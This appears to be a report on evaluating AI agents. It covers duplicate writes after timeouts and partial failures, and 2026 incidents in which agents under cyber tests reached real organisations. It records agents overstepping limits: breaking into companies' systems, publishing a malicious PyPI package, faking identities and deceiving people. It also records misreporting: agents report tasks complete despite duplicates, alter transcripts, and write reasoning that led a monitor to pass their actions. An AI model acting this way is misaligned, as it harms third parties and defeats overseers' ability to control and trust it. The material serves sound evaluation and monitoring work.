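A service may also return an error after carrying out a write, or stop halfway through a batch. The network may deliver one request twice, in which case the agent gets an ordinary success message and has no reason to check. An evaluator who looks up only the failed calls would miss the duplicate.

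*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes two mistakes an agent can make besides sending the write again. It may assume that the write succeeded, which leaves the customer uncharged if the request was lost. Or it may try to undo the write, and so refund a payment that never happened. An evaluator should therefore also check the ledger for missing effects and unnecessary refunds.

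### Duplicate rates in LIMBO

The largest study of these mistakes is LIMBO, which Li published in September 2026. It simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents do routine jobs such as billing several customers and notifying the finance team. Li tested nine models with twelve kinds of fault and graded 25,930 runs against an effect ledger.

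Each fault applies to one chosen write, and the agent gets the same reply whatever happened to that write. To check that the replies did not reveal the outcome, Li compared pairs of runs that differed only in whether the timed-out write had taken effect. The agents' next action was the same in 87% of these pairs and in 82% of pairs where nothing differed, so the agents could not tell whether the write had taken effect.

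The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate for six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and for two weaker ones, GPT-5.4 mini and MAI-Code 1.1 Flash.

| What happened to the write | What the agent saw | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took effect, reply lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Took effect, reply reported a server error | Error | 8% | 47% |
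| Took effect 90 seconds after the request | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| Network delivered it twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

When a reply was lost, the frontier models almost always checked whether the write had gone through, and the check gave the right answer. The same check could mislead them when the request was delayed. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to post an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement and published it again. The delayed original then appeared as well.

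Waiting before the second attempt didn't help either. In 123 runs with a delayed request, the agent waited at least a minute before repeating the write, and all 123 ended with a duplicate. Nearly all of these agents were using lists that take a few minutes to show new items. They waited as long as the documented lag, but started counting at the timeout, when the first write had not yet happened.

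Agents that avoided duplicates mostly did not retry. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest duplicate rate for delayed requests, 25%. In one run with the same LinkedIn fault, it asked the on-call operator instead of guessing. Agents also asked for help more often when they had no way to check. As a result, frontier models duplicated writes to services without a read-back in 13% of the runs where the write had taken effect, compared with about 30% for writes they could check but which had no protection against repeats.

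The double-delivery rate is almost the same for all eight models because it depends mainly on how many of the test's writes would add a second effect if repeated, and little on the models' decisions. A single duplicate rate would mix this property of the services with the agents' own mistakes, so it is better to report each kind of fault separately.

The wording of the task also affects how often agents duplicate actions. Li's instructions ended by asking for every action to happen exactly once. Without that sentence, the duplicate rate for delayed requests rose from 58% to 71% across six models. For faults that a check could resolve, it rose from 12% to 22%. Real users rarely add such a sentence, so a test that includes it may understate the duplicate rate in real use.

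### Why checking can't guarantee a single write

AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* explains that it is fairly simple to perform an action at most once, by sending one request, or at least once, by repeating the request until a confirmation arrives. Performing it exactly once is harder. Li proves that an agent can't guarantee this by checking alone. The proof concerns a write that adds a new effect each time and doesn't accept an idempotency key:

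1. Compare two situations that begin with the same timeout. In one, the request is lost for good. In the other, it takes effect after a delay.
2. Suppose the agent always completes the task when the request is lost. The only way to do so is to send the write again, so the agent does this within some time *T* after the timeout.
3. Until the delayed write takes effect, every check gives the same result in both situations. If the service's lists lag by a time *λ*, the results stay the same for that much longer.
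4. If the delay is longer than *T* + *λ*, the agent has seen exactly the same things in both situations when it decides to send the write again. It therefore sends it again in both.
5. In the situation with the delay, the original write then takes effect too, so there are two.

For example, if an agent always finishes within 10 minutes and the service's list lags by 2 minutes, any delay over 12 minutes leads to a duplicate. Better reasoning can't prevent this, because the information the agent needs doesn't exist yet. Li also tested software that blocked a repeat whenever the service's current data already contained the write. With a 90-second delay, 46% of those runs still produced a duplicate.

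An agent that knows the longest possible delay can wait that long, plus the lag, before it checks. When every delay was 90 seconds, software that waited 120 seconds got 99% of runs exactly right. But few providers publish their longest delay. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours, software that waited an hour got only 84% of runs exactly right, and the average run took 50 minutes.

### Why idempotency keys can

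Li's second proof concerns a service that carries out the write for each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. The agent sends the write with a key and resends it with the same key until it gets a confirmation. If a batch stops halfway, the service must continue from that point when it receives the same key again.

1. The first request, the agent's repeats, any delayed copy and any extra copy from the network all carry the same key. The service therefore carries out the write at most once.
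2. The agent doesn't stop until the service confirms the write. The service therefore carries it out at least once.
3. Together, these give exactly one write, however long a copy is delayed.

In LIMBO, eleven kinds of write needed this protection, but only two accepted a key. Li then changed the services so that all eleven did. With no other change and no instruction to use the keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% for delayed requests and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries.

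The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they tried again. After a delayed request, agents repeated the write with its original key 432 times, and none of these repeats caused a duplicate. Of the 56 repeats whose first request had no key, 68% caused a duplicate. Agents made up a new key for two other repeats, and both caused duplicates.

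An agent's choice of key can depend on how the keys are labelled. *RetryBench* gave GPT-5.6 Luna the correct key along with a second one that offered no protection. The model chose the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the second key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two stronger models chose correctly every time.

Real services also set conditions that the proof leaves out. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the company may delete a key used with the older version of its API once the key is at least 24 hours old, and a repeat after that counts as a new request. That version also saves error replies, so an agent that keeps using the right key may get the same server error each time. If it gives up and picks a new key, it may lose the protection against duplicate writes.

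### What the agents reported

In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs produced a duplicate, and the agent reported the task as complete in 90% of them. The final report had a field for actions with an uncertain outcome, but the agent left it empty in 80% of these runs. An evaluator who relied on the agents' reports would have missed most of the duplicates.

Roughly 85% of the duplicates followed a delayed request or a double delivery, where an immediate check could not have revealed the problem, so the agents were not necessarily hiding their mistakes. The evaluator needs the service's records to count duplicates correctly, because asking the model to be more honest or reading its written reasoning more closely would not fix the count.

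### Harm after partly completed code

Injected faults show what agents do when a particular failure happens. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (November 2026), Trofimov and Novikov studied failures that arose naturally in AppWorld, where agents run blocks of code that can each make several changes. If a block adds an item to a cart, creates an address and then crashes, the item and the address remain. The agent sees an error, rewrites the code and runs it again. In an initial analysis of 13,988 recorded runs, they found 1,897 blocks that had failed after at least one write request. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent sent the same writes again.

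Half of the 200 sampled episodes came from models released before 2025 and half from later ones. The researchers compared the databases before and after each failed block, then copied them again at the end of the run to see what the agent did next. Two language models labelled any change that the task didn't allow as harmful, and a human author reviewed all the harmful cases.

Trofimov and Novikov confirmed from the databases that 145 blocks had partly taken effect, and they could judge the outcome in 143 of these cases. In 30 of the 143, the agent went on to do something harmful, and each time the damage was still there at the end of the run. The rate of harm was 29.5% for the older models and 14.6% for the newer ones. Weighting for the larger number of older episodes in the full collection gives an overall estimate of 24.6%, with a 95% interval of 15.6–34.4%.

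Trofimov and Novikov also tested a simple rule for finding such harm automatically in the log. The rule raises an alarm if the agent's next block of code calls the same function as a write that the failed block had completed. The table shows the rule's results on all 51 harmful episodes in the sample, including 21 in which the databases had not confirmed a partial effect.

| Kind of harm | Episodes | Found by the rule |
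|---|---|---|
| Repeated an earlier effect | 28 | 21 (75%) |
| Deleted something or made a wrong new change | 23 | 0 |
| **All harm** | **51** | **21 (41%)** |

The rule rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed every case in which the harmful action was new. Its results would therefore look reliable to someone who checked only the cases it found. The missed cases included three episodes in which the agent emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run. In others, it ordered a product that nobody had asked for, or saved an address with the text of a message in place of the street. Some of these may be ordinary mistakes that would have happened without the crash, but the evaluator still has to count them, which requires comparing the final state with the task.

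The rule performed even worse on the newer models, finding only 15% of their harm, because most of it was not repetition. However, one small model, gpt-oss-20b, accounts for 86 of the 100 episodes from these models, so the result may not apply to newer models in general.

Searching for identical calls can also produce false duplicates. When Trofimov and Novikov matched writes by content, they found about 250 repeats that the task required, such as adding a product again after clearing the cart. Comparing each count with the number the task requires avoids this error.

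Idempotency keys helped less here than in LIMBO. In a 17-episode trial with gpt-oss-20b, Trofimov and Novikov asked the model to give each operation a key so that the software could block repeats. The amount of harm didn't clearly change, because the model gave the same operation a new key when it rewrote the code. The trial was small, but it suggests that repeating a single call with its old key is easier than recognising the same operation in new code.

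### How common these faults are

Neither study shows how often such harm happens in real use. The services in LIMBO are simulated, and Li chose the faults. The 56% figure is the share of delayed-request runs that produced a duplicate. AppWorld is also a simulation, and 136 of the 145 confirmed failures involved its shopping app.

To estimate the number of duplicates in a real deployment, an evaluator also needs to know how often the fault occurs. If one write in 10,000 is delayed and agents duplicate 56% of those, a million writes lead to about 56 duplicates. If only one write in a million is delayed, they lead to fewer than one. A company may be able to find its own rate by comparing its timeouts with the provider's records.

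Public bug reports are a poor source for this rate. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, sorted 57,240 discussions from the code repositories of tools that use the Model Context Protocol. Delays and missing replies made up 9.7% of the failures they used, and 91.3% of those failures were permanent. They point out that these are shares of reported problems, not failure rates. People are more likely to report a fault they can reproduce than a timeout that happened once.

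### Adding faults and a ledger to an existing test

An evaluator who has a working test needs to add a program that causes faults and a ledger that the agent can't reach. The test can be small. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) compared two ways of handling retries using two tasks and 300 runs.

Ready-made fault injectors may not produce the faults this test needs. The one Iannillo and colleagues built sits between the agent and its tools and requires no changes to either. But when it returns an error or no reply, it doesn't pass the request on, so these faults can't leave behind a write that the agent doesn't know about. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records real replies, then runs the agent again with a fault added. It answers matching calls from the recording, so writes among those calls don't reach the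 service a second time. To count duplicates, the evaluator should run the whole test against a mock or a provider's test mode.

The work takes eight steps:

1. **Choose the writes.** For each one, note whether the service offers a read-back and whether the tool accepts an idempotency key. The standard labels for tools have no field for keys, so look in the tool's list of inputs.
2. **Set up the ledger.** Have the service record every write it carries out, with the time, run number, content and key. Note whether each repeat changed anything.
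3. **Place the injector directly in front of the service.** There it also affects scripts that the agent writes and software that repeats requests automatically. In LIMBO, automatic repeats cut the share of faulty runs with exactly the right effects from 72% to 50%, before the models had made any decision.
4. **Prepare four faults and a normal run.** The table below describes the faults. Include the lost request, because otherwise an agent that never tries again would look perfect whenever a single request reaches the service.
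5. **Fix when each fault happens.** For example, apply it to the second charge in the run, and use the same schedule for every agent. If the service rejects that charge for an ordinary reason, save the fault for the next valid one.
6. **Test the setup with simple scripts.** Write three small programs that behave as the last three columns of the table describe, and check that the ledger contains the numbers shown.
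7. **Confirm that each fault happened.** In 55 of the 450 runs that Iannillo and colleagues planned with faults, none occurred, in some cases because the agent never used a tool. Xu had to repeat an experiment because the records didn't show which fault each trial had received.
8. **Close the ledger late.** Wait until every delayed request has arrived. Then compare the ledger with what the task required, look for deletions and other new changes, and note whether the agent reported each problem.

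| Fault | What the injector does | Always retries, no key | Never retries, no key | Retries with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost request | Discards the request and returns a timeout | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lost reply | Passes the request on, waits for the write, then returns a timeout | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Delayed request | Returns a timeout and passes the request on later | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Double delivery | Passes the request on twice and returns one success | 2 | 2 | 1 |

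## Finding effects that reached real third parties

An evaluator can set up a ledger only for the services they expect an agent to use. In 2026, several AI developers and a government institute discovered that agents under test had acted on organisations that had no part in the test. Nobody had planned to record those effects, so the evaluators had to look for them in old transcripts, network alerts and other people's records.

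The best-documented cases come from cybersecurity tests, most of which ask an agent to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. The evaluators had switched off the filters that normally stop a model from doing such work, so the rates below don't apply to ordinary use. Irregular, a company that builds these tests for AI developers, supplied the test environments in the Anthropic and Google cases, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests.

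| Case | What the agents reached | What revealed it | Time from start to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Three organisations' systems and a public software registry | A search of old transcripts | About three months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | One third party's system | Transcripts gathered for an outside reviewer | About seven months |
| Google | Three companies' systems | A notice from Irregular | About two months |
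| AISI | A public software project, its maintainers and other people | An alert about outgoing traffic | Three days |

### Anthropic's searches

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the news prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. The earliest was from April, so the evidence of it had been in the transcripts for about three months.

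Anthropic told the agents they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew this was false. A log of outgoing connections could have revealed the mistake during the first affected run. But according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored only some high-risk evaluations in real time and generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Agents broke into other organisations' systems in only six of the 141,006 runs, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them.

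In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and got into one company's application. In the sixth, Claude Mythos 5 published a software package that outside systems installed.

A record that counts only writes would miss much of this. Copying customers' data doesn't change the database, but the company has to treat the data as exposed. An evaluator should therefore list unauthorised reads separately, with the number of records and people involved. Anthropic also disclosed the writes later than the reads. Its July account of the Opus 4.7 incident covers the data that the agent extracted, and in September it added that the agent had also modified user records and deleted an account.

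The July search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic had used AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many, and the agents overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In one run from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 changed settings on a third party's system and read one person's private information. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that this test also came from Irregular.

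Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, sub-agents' logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

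Finding the known incidents again is a useful but weak check, because the searchers already knew what those incidents looked like. The result also doesn't rule out less serious effects. The first stage could flag only transcripts that contained some sign of internet access, so it could miss connections made by scripts.

### AISI's traffic alert

AISI found its incident much sooner. Its *Incident Report* states that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real software project on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every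 run and isolated the machines.

Over the following hours and days, staff reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and manual reading. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Agents had created false identities, sent messages and files to real people, and left public notes for other agents. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they aren't 19 separate incidents, and 122 runs are too few to estimate a precise rate.

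The discovery depended partly on luck. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* points out that the Tor traffic looked odd because the agents already had ordinary internet access. Their earlier activity had gone on for three days without an alert. AISI acknowledges that it had only general security monitoring and nothing designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. If the agent had used only ordinary connections, that monitoring might have missed its activity.

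If the agent should have no internet access, a single connection to an outside address justifies stopping the run. If it may use the internet, the evaluator needs a list of expected destinations and a record of what the agent sends to them, because a connection to GitHub, for example, could be a download or a message to a stranger.

Runs are also harder to compare when agents leave things behind on external services. In AISI's case, later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left on GitHub. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the agent found user accounts in the real company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created. Resetting the sandbox doesn't remove these leftovers, so one run can change the conditions of the next. An unexplained account is also useful evidence, because it gives investigators a reason to search earlier runs.

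### One package and 15 installations

The clearest example of downstream effects is the malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package was meant for a fictional company in the exercise, but anyone could install it.

PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically in less than an hour. By then, 15 real systems had installed and run it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware, and the agent went on to access that company's database. The agent had no information about the company when it uploaded the package.

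| Effect | Did the agent request it? | Number | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New PyPI account | Yes | 1 | Transcript, PyPI's account records |
| Versions of the package published | Yes | 3 | Transcript, PyPI's upload records |
| Installations on outside systems | No | 15 | Download records, data that the package sent back, the systems' owners |
| Unauthorised access to a company's database | Yes | 1 | Transcript, the company's access logs |

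The tool-call entry for a package upload doesn't show how many systems installed the package, so an evaluator has to count installations from other sources, each with a different error. A registry's download records include copies that nobody ran. Data that the package sends back omits systems that ran it but blocked its connection. If the two counts differ, the systems' owners may be able to explain why.

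An evaluator can also infer little about harm from the number of installations without knowing who made them. In July, Anthropic reported installations on 15 real systems and identified one as a security company's scanner. By September, it believed that all 15 belonged to security vendors that deliberately install new packages in isolated environments to test them. This makes the incident less alarming than 15 installations by ordinary users would have been, although one scanner still exposed its owner's systems.

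Removing the package stopped new installations but did not undo the earlier ones or return the information the agent had obtained. The evaluator can record in the ledger that all three published versions are gone, but each installation needs its own check.

In July, Anthropic gave the time online as roughly one hour. In September it gave about 90 minutes, then corrected that to less than an hour on 10 September. The same correction reduced the reported number of systems that the internal research model had penetrated from several to one. An evaluator should take such figures from the service's own records where possible and date every correction, so that readers can tell which version they have.

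### Why a monitor would have missed the package

A monitor can miss an incident even when the transcript contains the evidence. Anthropic tested this with part of the system it uses to review transcripts after a run. In this system, one language model looks for sabotage and reckless actions, and a second stage filters what it flags. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, and Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident.

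Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it was using was simulated, which led the monitor to classify its actions as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%.

Removing the reasoning doesn't always help. The monitor would have caught the internal research model's incident, but mainly because that agent noticed the harm and wrote about it. The monitor would probably have missed it if given only the tool calls and results. An evaluator should therefore scan each transcript both with and without the reasoning, and investigate anything either scan flags.

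It may also help to review tool results one at a time. Anthropic showed each result from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the agent had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. Before relying on this method, an evaluator would need to know how often it mistakes a simulated system for a real one.

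Filters that block dangerous work are less useful for finding real effects. Anthropic's cyber filters would have stopped the first three incidents, but they also flagged many steps the agents took before reaching the internet, because the exercise was to attack a practice system. Someone searching for real victims would have had to sort through all those alerts.

### Anthropic's revised explanation

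The agents' reasoning also influenced Anthropic's first explanation. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the agents had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they had pursued the task recklessly. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

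The transcripts had contained reasons for doubt from the start. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then concluded that this was not the real PyPI. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model had stopped once it recognised a real company, but later replays suggested that it rarely did so.

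The September explanation is better supported but still partly uncertain. Anthropic calls its evidence about Mythos 5's internal state inconclusive, and it relied heavily on language models to classify what the agents wrote. A disclosure should describe what an agent did separately from why it did it. The affected service's records can confirm that an agent deleted an account, regardless of what the agent believed.

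### Later disclosures and outside reviews

Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that a model had compromised a real website during its tests. Meta confirmed a case in early August. Martin then asked Irregular whether the problem had affected any other clients. The company replied that its investigation was continuing and that it could not give further details (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

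At least one more developer was affected. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three company systems in May. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular then described all four developers' cases as one issue and said it had told the developers in late July. Irregular had therefore apparently already notified Google when it declined to answer Martin's question. A count of public disclosures in early August would have found three affected developers instead of four.

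A fault in a shared test environment can affect everyone who uses it. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular attributes most of the issues it found to internet access controls. An evaluator who uses an outside company's tests should have a contract that requires the company to report such faults promptly to every client.

In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, by contrast, the agents had escaped a test environment instead of using a connection left open by mistake. iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026) carried a report, citing sources, that OpenAI did not notice the attack for a week, well after the threat had been contained. OpenAI's later 37-page account shows that the company had missed warning signs, according to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

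For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents posted on a shared message board. They estimated that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Only one or two agents were previously thought to be responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

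METR noted gaps in the data after its second draft, so OpenAI invited the researchers back and gave them a more complete set of transcripts. These still lacked a small fraction of the activity, and the researchers had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so an evaluator needs a second record that agents can't access.

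Anthropic has also agreed to an independent METR investigation of its four incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which should help METR look for cases that Anthropic missed. AISI is also planning a METR review. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. New cases have continued to appear. In September, Fortune reported that OpenAI agents had used an outside wiki as a message board.

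### How to search for effects on third parties

These cases suggest the following procedure for an evaluator who suspects that a test reached real organisations:

1. Stop similar runs and save the evidence. Keep the transcripts, outgoing traffic, environment settings and lists of accounts that agents created, all out of the agents' reach. Ask outside services to save their logs as well. Anthropic's fourth incident was more than six months old when the company found it, by which time a standard 180-day audit log would have expired.
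2. List every run before searching any of them. Include interrupted runs, sub-agents and tests that partners ran. For each one, check whether the agent actually had internet access, without relying on what the prompt told it.
3. Search the outgoing traffic first. Begin with runs that should have had no connections, then look for unexpected destinations in the others. This is quick and doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it was doing.
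4. Scan all the transcripts. Search for outside addresses, new accounts, uploads and messages, then have a language model review the matches with and without the agent's reasoning. AISI published a step-by-step guide to doing this with its open-source tool Inspect Scout in February 2026. Add a few transcripts with known effects to see whether the scan finds them.
5. Read the flagged runs by hand, along with other runs of the same task. Agents that face the same obstacle may reach the same third party, as they did in four of Anthropic's runs.
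6. Follow each effect outwards. For a package, find out who installed it. For a message, find out who received it and whether they opened any files. Look for accounts, scripts and changed settings that are still in place.
7. Contact the service that can stop the effect, then the affected organisations and people. Give them exact times, account names and addresses to search for. Tell the company that built the test, and ask whether other clients have had the same problem.
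8. Add what they find to the ledger and repeat the search if a new kind of effect turns up.

Notifying affected third parties is part of the measurement because they may hold the only record of what happened next and may not know there is anything to look for. When Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the activity. In September, Anthropic reported that it had notified everyone affected by the four incidents.

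AISI contacted GitHub before publishing its report. GitHub suspended the account the agent had created, removed leftover material and helped notify users, according to the law firm Lowenstein. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI worked with the affected company on a forensic investigation, which lets investigators compare records from both sides.

To catch problems sooner, Anthropic now asks partners that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify network settings before every evaluation. It also asks them to monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout, and to end the evaluation if the agent goes outside its permitted scope.

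### How to report that no harm was found

AISI wrote that its investigation "has not identified any resulting real-world harm". Its technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), says that no harm resulted "to the best of our knowledge". Both phrases correctly limit the claim to what AISI knows. Shortening them to "no harm resulted" would make the claim stronger.

"Harm" also needs a definition. AISI says some of the agents' actions had a limited real-world effect. A project maintainer had to review and reject malicious code, and GitHub had to clean up after the agents. Some readers would count that lost time as harm and others wouldn't, so a report should list the effects before judging whether they were harmful.

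How much "no evidence" tells us depends on what was searched. In its account of the AISI case, OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system queried a server where malicious files had been available. If that statement is based on a complete log of queries to the server, it is strong evidence that nobody was affected. Without such a log, somebody could have been affected without leaving any evidence.

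A careful statement of the findings lists the records searched, the period covered, the people contacted and the gaps that remain. For example, an evaluator might write: "We searched the transcripts and outgoing traffic from 188 of our 200 runs in March. The traffic records for the other 12 are missing. In three runs, the agent sent files to a total of five people outside the test. Four told us they had not opened the files, and we have not heard from the fifth. We have found no harm so far."

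## Whether agents behave the same when the service is simulated

In the 2026 incidents, agents acted on real services while writing that those services were simulated. Evaluators who use mocks have the opposite worry, that an agent might treat the real service differently from the mock. If so, even a perfect record of its writes to the mock would give the wrong estimate of how often it affects the real service.

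*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from robotics, in which the sim-to-real gap is the value of a metric in simulation minus its value in reality. If an agent makes unwanted writes in 20% of runs on a mock and would make them in 5% of runs on the real service, the gap is 15 percentage points. The gap can come partly from technical faults in the mock and partly from how the agent reacts to the mock.

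That reaction can raise or lower the count. An agent that suspects the services or tool results aren't real (simulation awareness) may take risks it would avoid with real people, so the mock would overstate the harm. An agent that suspects someone is testing its conduct (evaluation awareness) may behave better than usual, so the mock would understate the harm. In the invoice run, simulation awareness might make the agent more willing to post in the team chat, while evaluation awareness might stop it from posting at all.

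### Anthropic's replays

In September 2026, Anthropic tested whether its agents would have acted differently if they had seen evidence that their environment was real. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from several points in the transcript of the PyPI incident, edited what it had just seen, and let it continue for five turns. Another Claude model simulated the tool results, so nothing reached the internet.

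One set of replays started just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the malicious package. In about 11% of the unedited replays, the model wrote that the target might be real. That share rose to 88% when the researchers added signs of a real service, such as details of a genuine security certificate. But the share of replays in which the model acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%.

A blunter edit did stop Mythos 5 from uploading the package by its original route in every replay. The researchers added a line to a tool result stating that the address belonged to a live machine on the public internet, not a replica. In 22% of replays, the model still looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

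Claude Opus 4.7 had already accepted that its target was a real company, so for this model the researchers also varied the evidence about permission.

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 used the company's site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Registration record of a years-old business | 67% |
| Banner on the site forbidding access | 23% |
| Operator's note forbidding access | 0% |

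With the banner, nearly all the remaining activity was reading, not writing. An evaluator who varied only how real the service looked would have concluded that nothing affected this agent's behavior.

Mythos 5 also stopped more often when it had just read a reminder of the permitted scope. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

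### Anthropic's simulated replication

A replay starts with harmful or doubtful actions already in the agent's history, which may encourage it to continue. Anthropic therefore also built security exercises that agents attempted from the beginning. Agents could solve them only by going outside the permitted scope, onto an internet simulated by a language model acting as auditor. A run counted as severely harmful if the agent faked an identity, planted a malicious file, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system.

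In this 150-run test, Mythos 5 did at least one of these things 82% of the time. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both later models. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the systems as real but the people as bots or actors.

The two later models took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the rates to real services. The auditor may have revealed the simulation, for example by writing "human" messages that sounded like a language model. It also tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often agents face such impossible tasks in ordinary use.

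The problem also occurs outside security exercises. Anthropic gave the models coding and data-engineering tasks that they couldn't finish without crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

### AISI's replays

In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. In August, AISI wasn't yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI announced the results of its follow-up in October, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments in full.

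The researchers restarted the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. When a transcript becomes too long for a model to process, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to that summary, stating, for example, that the project's maintainer was not an authorised target and that the attack would affect real people. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, with a simulator supplying the tool results.

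Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. When researchers questioned it directly at the same point, about four clarifications were enough for it to say more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 replays.

These clarifications had less effect than Anthropic's single line about a live machine, possibly because of where they appeared. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool result, while AISI's clarifications were scattered through a long summary that still listed the attack among the next steps.

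Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this is partly because it more often recognised that the situation might be a test of its conduct.

### Different simulations, different rates

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Four of the models also appear in Anthropic's replication.

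| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Part of the difference comes from what each team counted. For example, Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of AISI's runs, which would have counted as severe harm in Anthropic's test. The scenarios also differed. Both teams found Mythos 5 the worst of these models, but an evaluator predicting how often Opus 5 would cause harm could have chosen 31% or 1%.

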